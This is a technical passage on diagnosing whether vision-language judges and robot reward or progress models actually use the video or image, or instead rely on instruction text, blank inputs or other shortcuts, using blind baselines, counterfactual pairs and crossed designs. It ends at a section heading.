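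The two benchmarks with the largest gains generate their questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks whether a book or another object is closer, the answer is the book in 60 of 64 cases. MMMU has few such patterns, but GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, presumably from general knowledge. An ordinary blind test would not distinguish MMStar from VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, because the untrained model scores about 25 on both. Training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

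The test also scores how easily each question can be answered from text alone, which designers can use to choose which questions to remove. Brown and colleagues' hand-written filters removed 54% of VSI-Bench. For one model fine-tuned on similar questions, the score without video then fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4.

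A benchmark of robot attempts can have both kinds of shortcut. A language model may know that threading a needle is harder than moving an apple, and it could also learn that 90% of the apple attempts in this benchmark succeeded. If the training and test sets share instructions, the probe can memorise each instruction's success rate. If each instruction appears in only one set, the probe can learn only which kinds of task or wording tend to succeed.

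On small, balanced sets, cross-validation can push a blind probe below chance. If an instruction has five successes and five failures, holding out one success leaves four successes and five failures, so a probe that predicts the more common outcome wrongly predicts failure. The reverse happens for each held-out failure, and the probe scores zero. A score well below 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the text is misleading, because balanced outcomes can produce it on their own.

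### Can the data be solved blind, and does this judge work blind?

Training a text-only predictor on the benchmark's labels shows whether the data set can be solved without the recording, while hiding the recording from an existing judge shows what that judge does without it. The results can differ because, even in a benchmark where the instruction predicts the outcome, a judge that has never seen the labels may not know which tasks succeed. For a success detector, the following baselines cover both questions, each using slightly more input than a bare guess.

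| Predictor | Input | What a balanced accuracy above 0.5 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | None | Cannot happen |
| Instruction-only classifier, trained on the labels | Instruction | Success rates differ between instructions |
| The judge with a blank recording | Instruction and black frames | The judge expects success on the tasks that usually succeed |
| The judge with another episode's recording | Instruction and an unrelated real video | The same, with input closer to what the judge normally sees |
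| The judge with the first frame only | Instruction and the scene before the robot moves | The scene, robot or laboratory helps predict the outcome |

The instruction-only classifier does best if it accepts every instruction whose success rate is above the average for the whole benchmark. It can score highly when a benchmark mixes sources with different success rates. In RH20T, where people steered the robots, 93% of the labelled attempts succeeded, compared with 6% in PhAIL, which used trained policies. If a benchmark drew the same number of attempts from each at random, a classifier that used only the source would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Instructions from different laboratories often differ in style, so the text alone may reveal the source. FailBench avoids this problem by calculating balanced accuracy within each source and then averaging the results.

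Within a single instruction, a judge given a blank recording can score above 0.5 only by luck, so it is more useful to compare its verdict on the blank recording with its verdicts on the real ones. If the judge accepts the apple task with black frames and also accepts 70% of the recordings in which the apple is dropped, a bias toward accepting that task may explain those false successes. If it rejects the task with black frames but still accepts the recordings of dropped apples, something in the videos is causing the false successes.

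An evaluator who replaces the recording with an unrelated one can measure two things. The first is the share of these mismatched pairs that the judge accepts. This is an error rate, because the correct verdict on "put the apple in the bowl" is "no" when the video shows a drawer opening. The second is how well the verdicts agree with the outcomes of the original attempts. If the replacement videos are chosen at random, any agreement above chance must come from the instruction.

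A person might reasonably use the first frame to predict the outcome, for example if it shows an apple at the edge of the robot's reach. But the frame does not show the outcome, so a reward should not depend on it. A judge that scores 0.75 with the full recording and 0.70 with only the first frame has learned much more about which starting conditions tend to lead to failure than about how to tell whether an attempt failed.

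Even a large difference between the full and blind scores can hide what happens on individual attempts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of judges that locate errors in an agent's work, notes that the judge's accuracy minus a simple predictor's accuracy equals its gains (cases where only the judge is right) minus its losses (cases where only the predictor is right). If a blind predictor gets 80 of 100 attempts right and the judge gets 85, the judge may have corrected 5 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 18 and made 13 new ones. The recording changed far more verdicts in the second case, many of them for the worse.

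### A clock for progress models

A progress model needs one more baseline, because progress usually rises with time. The standard measure is *value-order correlation*, the rank correlation between the scores a model gives to successive moments and the order of those moments. For *n* moments without ties, it equals

1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a moment's place in time and the place of its score when the scores are sorted. A score of 1 means that the model's progress estimates always rise.

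A clock that outputs *t*/*T*, the elapsed time divided by the length of the recording, needs neither the images nor the instruction. Its scores rise at every step, so every *d* is zero and the correlation is 1 for any recording, including one in which the robot never moves.

The measure can also penalise a judge for being right. Suppose the arm drops the apple after the third of five moments and then moves away, so that true progress is 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. A judge that returns exactly these values ranks the moments 1st, 4th, 5th, 3rd and 2nd from least to most progress. The squared differences between these ranks and the time order sum to 18, so the judge's correlation is 1 − 108/120 = 0.1, while the clock still gets 1. Most evaluations of progress use successful demonstrations, on which the accurate judge and the clock would be hard to tell apart.

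Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, acknowledge this weakness. Their score for each moment is the log probability of the answer "True", given the video so far. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the value-order correlation was 0.942 on 497 successful episodes. The model receives a longer video at each step, so it could in principle judge progress by length. For the correlation measurement, the team also rescales each episode's scores to run from 0 to 1, so a failed attempt whose probability of success barely rises can look the same as a completed one. They use the unscaled scores to compare attempts.

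To test whether elapsed time alone explained the scores, Chen and colleagues paired the final state of videos from 20 tasks with all 20 instructions. They rescaled the grid of scores so that each row and column summed to 1, then measured the share of the total weight on the correct pairs. A judge that tracked only elapsed time would have a share of 0.05. The share was 0.420 for TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.376 for TOPReward with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, and 0.149 for Robometer-4B. In a second check on 150 successful episodes, the average log probability was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%.

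These checks rule out a score that only tracks elapsed time, but a model could pass them by looking for the objects named in the instruction. It would score an apple video low for "fold the towel" even if it couldn't detect whether the apple reached the bowl. Testing for that ability requires failed attempts. With Qwen3-VL-32B, a success score built from the same probabilities separated 150 successful attempts from 129 failed ones with an AUROC of 0.965.

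An instruction-only baseline would help interpret that figure. Judging by the paper's counts, the successes seem to come from a collection with 22 tasks and the failures from one with 23, with only 6 tasks in both. A text-only classifier trained on these labels could then identify most outcomes without any video. TOPReward was not trained on the labels, so it cannot have memorised them, but it may still score some instructions higher than others regardless of the video. Scoring the same instructions with blank videos would show how much this contributes to the figure.

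### Preference reward models that barely need the image

The most complete blind test of reward judges uses preference reward models. Li and colleagues built these models from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, by replacing the part that produces text with a layer that outputs a single score. They trained a separate model on each of three preference data sets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) and measured how often it scored the preferred answer higher, where guessing gives 50%. They removed the images during training, during testing, or both.

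| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

The second row is about the data. A model that has never seen an image can predict nearly all the preferences that the full model can. The last row is about the judge. This model was trained with images and kept almost all of its accuracy when they were removed only at test time.

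Answer length does not explain most of the text-only models' accuracy. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, accuracy fell only slightly. The models trained on POVID seem to have learned to penalise extra description. When the team slightly reworded one pair of answers, both the text-only and full models preferred the wrong one.

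A text cue that works in one data set may fail in another, so the team also tested each model on the two data sets it had not trained on. Average accuracy was 91.4% on the data set a model had trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID had a perfect score on that set but scored 47.8% on one of the others, slightly worse than guessing.

Poor transfer alone does not implicate the text, because the images and annotation rules also differ between data sets. Li and colleagues therefore designed a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation:

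1. Train the full model on one data set, with images.
2. Train a text-only model on the same data set, starting from the same weights.
3. Run the text-only model on the test set of a different data set, and separate the pairs it ranks correctly from those it ranks wrongly.
4. Measure the full model's accuracy on each group, and subtract the accuracy on the second group from the accuracy on the first.

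For example, if the full model is right on 85% of the pairs that the text-only model gets right and on 45% of those it gets wrong, the degradation is 40 points. The degradation would be zero if the two models' errors were unrelated. Across the six combinations of training and test set, it ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. When the learned text cues favored the wrong answer, the full model usually followed them, even though it had an image that could have corrected the error.

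Some of the 39.5 points may have other causes. Both models will tend to fail on pairs that are mislabeled or whose answers are almost equally good. A judge can also fairly rely on the text in this task when it shows that an answer contradicts itself. A second full model with a different random start would be a useful comparison, because two image-reading models would share errors from bad labels and close calls. These causes are unlikely to explain the whole gap, given how little accuracy the models lost without images.

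### Judges with black and unrelated images

Li and colleagues trained their own reward models on data with known shortcuts, but many pipelines use a general-purpose VLM as the judge without further training. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 judges, mostly models of this kind, with a few specialist critics. Each judge gave a score from 1 to 10 to a written response to a question about an image, then scored the same response again after the team had changed the input. In one condition the team replaced the image with a black one, and in another with an unrelated one. They wrote the questions to require the image, so a good judge should lower its score in both conditions.

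The benchmark measures how much of the possible drop in score occurs. If *y* is the original score and *ŷ* the new one, each response contributes max(0, *y* − *ŷ*)/(*y* − 1), and the result is the average over all responses with *y* above 1. A response that goes from 9 to 7 contributes 2/8, or 0.25. The result is 1 if the judge always lowers its score to the minimum.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
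|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 |

On average, a response kept nearly three quarters of its points above the minimum when the image was replaced with a black one, and about half when it was replaced with an unrelated one. The judges often missed that a response did not fit its image, but they reliably noticed when it did not fit its question. When an unrelated question replaced the original, the average was 0.976. LLaVA-Critic-72B did worse than the average on images even though it was fine-tuned for judging.

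The models differ too much to support a general claim that VLM judges ignore images. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 penalised almost every unrelated image, while GPT-5.1 mostly did not, although all three are strong general models. The measure slightly overstates how sensitive the judges are. It counts only falls in the score, so a judge whose scores vary at random gets more than zero even if it never uses the image.

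Forcing a judge to score a response about a black image may seem unfair. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges with the option to abstain, and the judges abstained on between 6.5% and 26.1% of the samples. Excluding those samples changed overall scores little, but scores on the conditions with missing input dropped from 0.223 to 0.153 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.377 to 0.176 for a Qwen model. The judges probably abstained on samples where they noticed the missing input, so excluding those samples leaves the cases where they did not notice. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that the option to abstain made the judges worse.

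Cai and colleagues ran their blank-image check in JUPE on 11 judges, each without an explanation and with three kinds of explanation. Discriminability fell in 40 of the 44 combinations. This count doesn't show how large the changes were, and a judge can benefit from the image on some questions while relying on the text for others.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) identifies an answer's informativeness as one text cue that competes with the image. Judges in the study often preferred the more informative of two answers, even when they could recognise that it conflicted with the image.

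### When only the relevant detail disappears

Removing a whole image is a crude test because a judge's score could change when the screen goes black even if the judge ignores the detail that matters. An apple dropped beside a bowl, for example, changes only a small part of each frame. Two studies from 2026 remove only the relevant detail or remove detail gradually. Both tested VLMs that answer questions about images, not reward judges, so their results are evidence about the models that developers use to build judges.

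Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used software to find the object that a question mentions, blurred that region, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Across six open VLMs and three benchmarks, the probabilities barely changed for between 40% and 97% of the questions. The models did not ignore images altogether. In a check on one model, blurring the whole image left only 6% of the outputs nearly unchanged, compared with about 42% when only the relevant region was blurred.

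The part of each model that processes the image did register the blur. Zhang took 83 questions on which one model's output had barely changed and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal image features. The classifiers distinguished blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time, whereas the models changed their answers on only 2% to 11% of these questions. Those low rates are partly built in, at least for the model used to select the questions, because Zhang chose questions on which its output had barely changed. Detecting blur is also easier than reading what an image shows, so the classifiers' success does not prove that the features contained the answer.

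Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, come closer to testing that. They used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it repeated its original answer when shown the edited picture.

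The team then trained classifiers to read the count from the model's internal state at each layer. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar answer to an edited picture, a classifier at some middle layer favoured the correct count. At later layers, the classifiers' readings shifted back towards the familiar answer. To test which layers affected the output, the team copied internal states from the run on the edited picture into the run on the normal one. States from the last layers moved the output towards the edited count, while states from early and middle layers had little effect. A judge with the same weakness could represent a dropped apple internally and still report that the apple reached the bowl.

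Zhou and colleagues also blurred whole images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even outlines were unrecognisable. Depending on the model, between 28.7% and 48.1% of answers stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct.

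The unchanged answers may be highly accurate because the model says "no" whenever it cannot see. Its original "no" answers would then stay the same, and most of those were right. A success detector that says "yes" whenever it cannot see would produce the same pattern on successful attempts. An evaluator who blurs recordings should therefore count unchanged verdicts on failed attempts separately, because those are the false successes.

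### How far to trust a blind score

Blank recordings are unlike anything in a judge's training. A judge may answer "no" to black frames because they contain no robot, yet rely on the instruction whenever it sees ordinary footage of a kitchen. Its blind score would be 0.5, and the test would miss its reliance on the instruction. A recording from another episode looks more normal, but a judge can reject it for showing the wrong objects. Training a new model without images, as Thomason and colleagues and Li and colleagues did, avoids unfamiliar input, but the new model's score describes the data, not the original judge.

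A high blind score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the full judge uses it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) traces this objection through research on language inference, where classifiers that saw only one sentence did well, but it remained unclear how models that saw both behaved. If 90 of 100 apple attempts succeed, a success detector without the video could be right 90% of the time by accepting every attempt, yet the same detector might catch all ten failures when it has the video. Because the instruction and the recording usually agree, a correct verdict does not show which one the judge relied on. *Auditing Failure Attribution* handles this by moving one cue within an agent's record while leaving the real error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

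A low blind score also does not guarantee that a model understands its inputs. Feng and colleagues showed this with an altered version of SNLI. They added one code word to the first sentence and another to the second, so that each pair of codes identified the answer but neither code did so alone. A model that sees both sentences can therefore get every answer right without understanding either one, even though the codes don't help a model that sees only one sentence.

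Real data contain weaker versions of the same thing. When the team gave their one-sentence classifier one extra word, the last noun of the other sentence, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the examples it had previously failed, which researchers would have labelled "hard". In one case, the word "camera" was enough for it to classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. People who pose for a camera in these descriptions are usually smiling.

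Robot recordings could hide an outcome in the same way. Suppose one laboratory's robot always succeeds with apples and fails with needles, while another's does the reverse. Neither the instruction nor the room predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it before either robot moves. The first-frame baseline would detect this because it includes both.

A baseline that sees only the start of a recording would miss a cue that appears later. For example, if operators stop recording as soon as a task succeeds but let failed attempts run to a time limit, the length of the video predicts the outcome. A classifier given only the length would expose this cue, but someone has to suspect it before they can test for it. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way a model might cheat, so each blind baseline rules out only the shortcut it was built to find.

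## Does the verdict change when only the recording, or only the instruction, changes?

A *counterfactual pair* is two test items that differ in one controlled way that should change the correct verdict. For example, both items might have the instruction "put the apple in the bowl", but the apple lands in the bowl in one recording and on the table in the other. Because the text is identical, a judge that gets both right cannot have relied on the text alone. This holds for every text shortcut, including those nobody thought to build a blind baseline for.

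### One question, two images

In the first VQA data set, a model could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" and be right 87% of the time. Goyal, Khot and colleagues reported this figure in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017) and built a second version of the data set, VQA v2, to remove this advantage. For each question and image, they showed paid workers 24 similar images, and the workers picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, if the question was whether an umbrella was upside down and the original image showed an upright one, the workers looked for an image with an upside-down umbrella.

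NaturalBench, a VQA benchmark that Baiqi Li, Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues published in 2024, groups two images with two questions, and each question has a different answer for each image. A model that ignores the picture answers a question the same way for both images, so it gets at most one of them right, but its ordinary accuracy can still reach 50%. The benchmark instead reports how often a model answers one question correctly for both images, both questions correctly for one image, and all four combinations correctly. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero on all three.

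The same rule suits a success detector. A pair counts as correct only if the judge accepts the successful attempt and rejects the failed one. On the RH20T recordings, a judge that always answers "success" has a plain accuracy of 93% but would get no pairs right. A judge that answers "success" at random with probability *p* gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%.

Pair scores are closely related to the effect size used earlier, which is the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each with one success and one failure. It gets 40 pairs right, accepts both attempts in 45, rejects both in 10, and reverses 5 by accepting the failure and rejecting the success. It has accepted 85 successes and 50 failures, so the effect size is 35 percentage points, which equals the 40 correct pairs minus the 5 reversed ones.

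The judge accepted both attempts in 45 pairs, which may be because it is lenient or because it ignores the recording. Comparing the two scores in each pair distinguishes these causes, because a judge that is only lenient still scores the successful attempt higher.

### Crossing instructions with recordings

A single pair changes only one input. To find out which input drives a score, an evaluator needs a *crossed design*, which means scoring every recording under every instruction. The smallest useful version has two recordings and two instructions. Suppose an apple, a bowl and a plate are on a table, and one recording shows a robot putting the apple in the bowl while the other shows it putting the apple on the plate. Each instruction asks for one of these actions, and the evaluator scores both recordings under both instructions.

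Each score then splits into four parts:

*s*(*q*, *v*) = μ + α(*q*) + β(*v*) + γ(*q*, *v*)

Here μ is the grand mean, the average of all the scores. The instruction effect α(*q*) is the average score under instruction *q* minus μ, and the recording effect β(*v*) is the average score of recording *v* minus μ. The interaction γ(*q*, *v*) is what remains, and it measures how much the score depends on the combination of instruction and recording.

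Three invented judges show how the parts differ:

| Judge | Instruction | Recording: apple in bowl | Recording: apple on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "Put the apple in the bowl" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| | "Put the apple on the plate" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Instruction-driven | "Put the apple in the bowl" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| | "Put the apple on the plate" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Recording-driven | "Put the apple in the bowl" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
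| | "Put the apple on the plate" | 0.9 | 0.2 |

All three judges give 0.9 to the apple in the bowl under the bowl instruction, but the score breaks down differently for each. For the grounded judge, every row and column averages 0.5, so α and β are zero and the interaction is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The instruction-driven judge has a grand mean of 0.55, an instruction effect of 0.30 and a recording effect of 0.05, which add up to 0.9 and leave an interaction of zero. The recording-driven judge also has an interaction of zero, because its grand mean of 0.55 and recording effect of 0.35 add up to 0.9. In this design, whether the task succeeded depends entirely on whether the instruction and the recording match, so a judge with no interaction cannot be assessing success.

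A judge that relies mainly on one input can pass a test that changes only that input. If the evaluator keeps the recording of the apple in the bowl and changes the instruction to the plate, the grounded judge's score falls by 0.8 and the instruction-driven judge's by 0.6. Both appear to detect the mismatch, and only the recording-driven judge fails the test. If the evaluator keeps the bowl instruction and changes the recording, the recording-driven judge's score falls by 0.7 and it passes, while the instruction-driven judge's falls by only 0.1.

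Many mismatch tests report the mean score of matched pairs minus the mean score of mismatched pairs. This gap is 0.8 for the grounded judge and zero for the other two, so it detects both errors but doesn't distinguish them. NaturalBench's first two scores do. With a threshold of 0.5, the instruction-driven judge accepts both recordings under the bowl instruction and rejects both under the plate instruction. It is therefore right about both instructions for one recording, but never right about both recordings for the same instruction. The recording-driven judge has the opposite pattern.

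Hessel and Lee applied this decomposition to models of images and text in *Does My Multimodal Model Learn Cross-Modal Interactions?* (2020). They ran each trained model on every combination of the texts and images in a test sample, removed the interaction from its outputs, and measured the accuracy of the resulting predictions. On many of their seven classification tasks, accuracy barely fell, even though the models could combine the two inputs. The method needs no edited data, but the number of scores grows with the square of the sample size, so crossing 100 instructions with 100 recordings takes 10,000 scores.

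The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a judge adds up evidence in log odds and gives the four combinations odds of 81, 9, 9 and 1 to 1, so there is no interaction in log odds. The corresponding probabilities, 0.988, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, have an interaction of −0.08 in the first cell because probabilities bunch together near 1. A reversal, where one recording scores higher under the bowl instruction and the other scores higher under the plate instruction, is safer evidence because no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove it.

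### A crossed test with real scores

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came close to a crossed design with the reward model Robometer. It used 3,584 simulated attempts in which a robot was supposed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some attempts succeeded, and others opened the upper drawer instead. The paper kept the frames the same and changed only the instruction. The table gives the average probability of success that Robometer assigned.

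| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "Open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

A judge that scored attempts by whether they opened the drawer named in the instruction would have a large positive interaction in the first two rows. Robometer's is about −0.02. Asking for the top drawer slightly raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle one, and asking for the bottom drawer, which neither group had opened, raised them further. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also scored the wrong drawer higher. Under "open the top drawer", it gave 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to attempts that opened the top drawer.

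These scores are wrong, but they did not come from the instruction. Under the top-drawer instruction, attempts that opened neither drawer far enough to count averaged only 0.105, so the scores depended heavily on the recording. They seem to reflect whether a drawer opened, regardless of which one. In the crossed design's terms, Robometer is mostly recording-driven, at least among instructions about drawers.

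The two columns average different attempts, not matched recordings, and the two outcomes had different standards. A success had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm, while the upper drawer, already partly open, only had to move another 20 mm. The different standards could justify slightly lower scores in the second column under "open the top drawer", but they don't explain why scores in the first column were higher under the wrong instructions.

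In the last row, where the instruction was about a cup, every score fell sharply. An evaluator who tested only unrelated instructions like this one would have wrongly concluded that Robometer's scores reliably depend on the instruction.

### One video, two plausible instructions

*ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest test of near mismatches for progress models. The team used ManiSkill, a robot simulator, to generate videos of a robot picking up one of two objects on a table and putting it in place. Each video comes with the correct instruction and a wrong one that names the other object. There are 500 such pairs, covering 25 types of object, and the videos average 31.7 frames. The team checked the simulator's records to confirm that the gripper never approached the other object, even where the camera angle made it look close. True progress is therefore zero throughout under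 the wrong instruction, and it increases at every recorded step under the correct one.

The paper uses value-order correlation, the rank correlation between scores and time, for the correct instruction. For the wrong instruction it adds the *false progress suppression ratio*:

suppression = 1 − (time during which the score rises) / (length of the video)

If the score rises during 24 of 30 time steps, suppression is 1 − 24/30 = 0.2. A perfect judge has a suppression of 1, but so does a judge whose score never changes. Hu and colleagues therefore also report *expert progress coverage*, the share of time during which the score rises under the correct instruction, which should be close to 1. Their last measure, the *correct–mismatch progress gap*, is the average final score under the correct instruction minus the average peak score under the wrong one.

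| Progress model | Value-order correlation | False progress suppression | Coverage, correct instruction | Progress gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRM | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.159 | 0.373 |
| R²VLM | 0.916 | 0.184 | 0.791 | −0.050 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.902 | 0.361 | 0.731 | 0.266 |
| Robometer | 0.983 | 0.240 | 0.978 | 0.366 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.945 | 0.383 | 0.723 | 0.756 |
| ARS with Qwen3.6-27B | 0.995 | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.904 |

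Robometer has an almost perfect value-order correlation but poor suppression. Its score rises during 98% of the video under the correct instruction and still rises during 76% under the wrong one. A flat score with random noise would rise about half the time, so noise does not explain this. Tiny increases do not explain it either, because ignoring rises of 0.01 or less improved Robometer's suppression only to 0.306. Unfamiliar graphics are also an unlikely cause, since its training data included ManiSkill recordings.

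The difference between how often a judge's score rises under the correct instruction and how often it rises under the wrong one is a rough measure of how much the judge uses the object's name. The difference is 22 percentage points for Robometer, 9 for SOLE-R1, and 5 for LRM. LRM returns only eleven possible values, and its score rarely rises under either instruction, so its high suppression is weak evidence that it rejects the wrong object. R²VLM's score rises slightly more often under the wrong instruction than under the correct one. For ARS, an inspection procedure for general-purpose VLMs that the paper introduces, the difference is 83 points, so the task is not too hard for current models.

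The progress gap depends on the scale of the output. For the same model and videos, TOPReward's gap is 0.756 when computed from the probability of the word "true" and 0.129 when computed from the log probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

This benchmark can show that a judge gives credit for work on the wrong object. If a score rises under both instructions, it is tracking the video, or perhaps only elapsed time. The benchmark cannot show that a judge answers from the instruction, because it pairs each video with two instructions but has no matching video in which the robot moves the other object or fails. A judge that answered from the instruction alone would have flat scores, full suppression and no coverage, but a judge that cannot interpret the simulator's images could produce the same results. The simulator could supply a matching video by having the robot pick up the other object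 from the same starting scene.

### Doing less, more or something else

ProgressCompass uses general-purpose VLMs to give Robometer the robot's current step in a task. To test it, Zhang and colleagues built 15 cases in which the instruction and the video do not match. In the early-stop cases, the video ends before the task is finished, so the score should stop at the progress made. In the extra-steps cases, the team deleted steps from the instruction, so the video shows more than the instruction requires and the score should reach 100. In the mismatch cases, the instruction comes from an unrelated field, so the score should stay at zero.

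On the early-stop cases, TOPReward was off by an average of 50.3 points on the 100-point scale and Robometer by 32.7, compared with 7.3 for ProgressCompass. On the extra-steps cases, ProgressCompass was off by 15.8 points and the other models by 24.0 to 40.2. On the mismatch cases, ProgressCompass never gave a score above zero, while Robo-Dopamine was off by 49.1 points, TOPReward by 32.5 and ProgressLM by 25.4.

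Some of these errors come from how the team ran the models. They rescaled TOPReward's scores to run from 0 to 100 in each video, which makes a flat zero impossible and forces an unfinished task to reach 100 at some point. They also gave Robo-Dopamine the last frame of each video as its goal image, so every video ended at the goal by definition. A score that rose steadily from 0 to 100 with elapsed time would be off by an average of 50 points on a mismatch, almost exactly Robo-Dopamine's error.

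VLAC, another progress model, scored a perfect zero on the mismatches, but it ended at −63.8 when the instruction was correct, so its low scores do not show that it recognised the mismatch. The size of each error is uncertain because there were only 15 cases across three conditions. The early-stop cases are the most relevant to false success because only the recording changes.

### One prompt, two videos

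*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text fixed on a much larger scale. Its 8,000 pairs test reward models that score generated videos. Each pair has an original video and a version made worse in a known way, so the pairs need no hand labelling. Two of the eight kinds of change reuse the original frames. *Temporal shuffle* cuts a video into six segments and rearranges them so that none stays in place. *Frame hold* keeps 8 to 12 frames and repeats each until the next kept frame, which makes the motion stutter.

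Every judge scores the two videos separately, and the original should score higher. Ties count as errors, so a judge that based its scores on the prompt alone would get every pair wrong.

| Judge | Temporal shuffle | Frame hold | Video from a weaker generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 64.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1% | 60.8% | 82.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 47.7% | 49.5% | 88.2% |
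| People | 100% | 93% | 98% |

VideoReward was the best of nine specialised reward models on the shuffled videos, and six of the nine scored no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The same judges usually preferred a video from a stronger generator to one from a weaker generator given the same prompt. They evidently use the video, but they rely much more on how the frames look than on their order.

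More frames did not solve the problem. Increasing the number of frames from four to each model's maximum raised accuracy on shuffled videos by an average of 1.5 points. VideoReward reached 66.1%, the highest score of any model at any frame count, while GPT-4.1 got worse.

A success detector with the same weakness could confuse putting an apple in a bowl with taking it out, because the two recordings can contain nearly the same frames. The final frame would be enough to distinguish these two actions, but not to judge a task whose instruction specifies an order, such as switching off the stove before moving the pan.

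Li and colleagues also found a reason to prefer pairs that differ in only one respect. In GenAI-Bench, an established benchmark of generated videos, people compared complete videos from different generators. The generators' identities alone predict 74.1% of these preferences, so a reward model could do well on such a benchmark by recognising generators.

### The same actions, a different outcome

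Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, built controlled successes and failures in MiniGrid, a simulator in which an agent moves around a grid, picks up keys and opens doors. Their benchmark, GridWM-Judge, has three versions of each attempt. The *full* version succeeds. The *no-cue* version hides some early evidence but still succeeds, so the correct verdict stays the same. For the *counterfactual* version, the team changes something in the scene and replays the same actions, which now fail. In one example, the agent takes a key, unlocks a door and reaches the goal. In the counterfactual version, the team moves the goal before the attempt begins, so the same actions lead to the wrong place.

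One test used 18 pairs of full and counterfactual attempts. Judges read the goal, looked at key frames combined into a single picture, and answered "yes" or "no". Qwen3-32B accepted every success but got no pair right. GPT-5.4 accepted only one of the 18 successes.

GPT-4o got 22% of pairs right when the frames were combined in one picture and 72% when they were separate images. The prompt wording and run date also differed, so the layout may not be the only cause. Across all ten models, the improvement in pair scores was not statistically significant.

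A larger test with 432 groups replaced the written goal with one successful attempt, and the judge had to decide whether another attempt achieved the same goal. GPT-5.4 got 32.2% of pairs right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 8.8%. A judge that guesses at random can reach 25%, so GPT-5.4 did only slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse because it rejected most of the successes.

This test had no written instruction, so the poor scores do not show that the judges answered from one. To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave two judges some facts about each attempt as text, leaving out the goal and the outcome. On 98 groups, GPT-5.4's pair score rose from 46.9% with frames to 76.5% with text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 60.2% to 92.9%, and reached 99.0% with both frames and text. The judges had probably misread the pictures or failed to work out the goal from them. The evidence is weaker for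 GPT-5.4, because the interval for its gain included zero when the team treated whole environments, rather than single groups, as the sampling units.

A similar control would be useful for robot judges. Suppose a judge watches a video of a robot dropping an apple and accepts the attempt as a success. If it rejects the attempt when a sentence states that the apple is on the table, it can use evidence of failure once it has that evidence. If it still accepts the attempt, better vision will not help.

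### Changes that should leave the verdict alone

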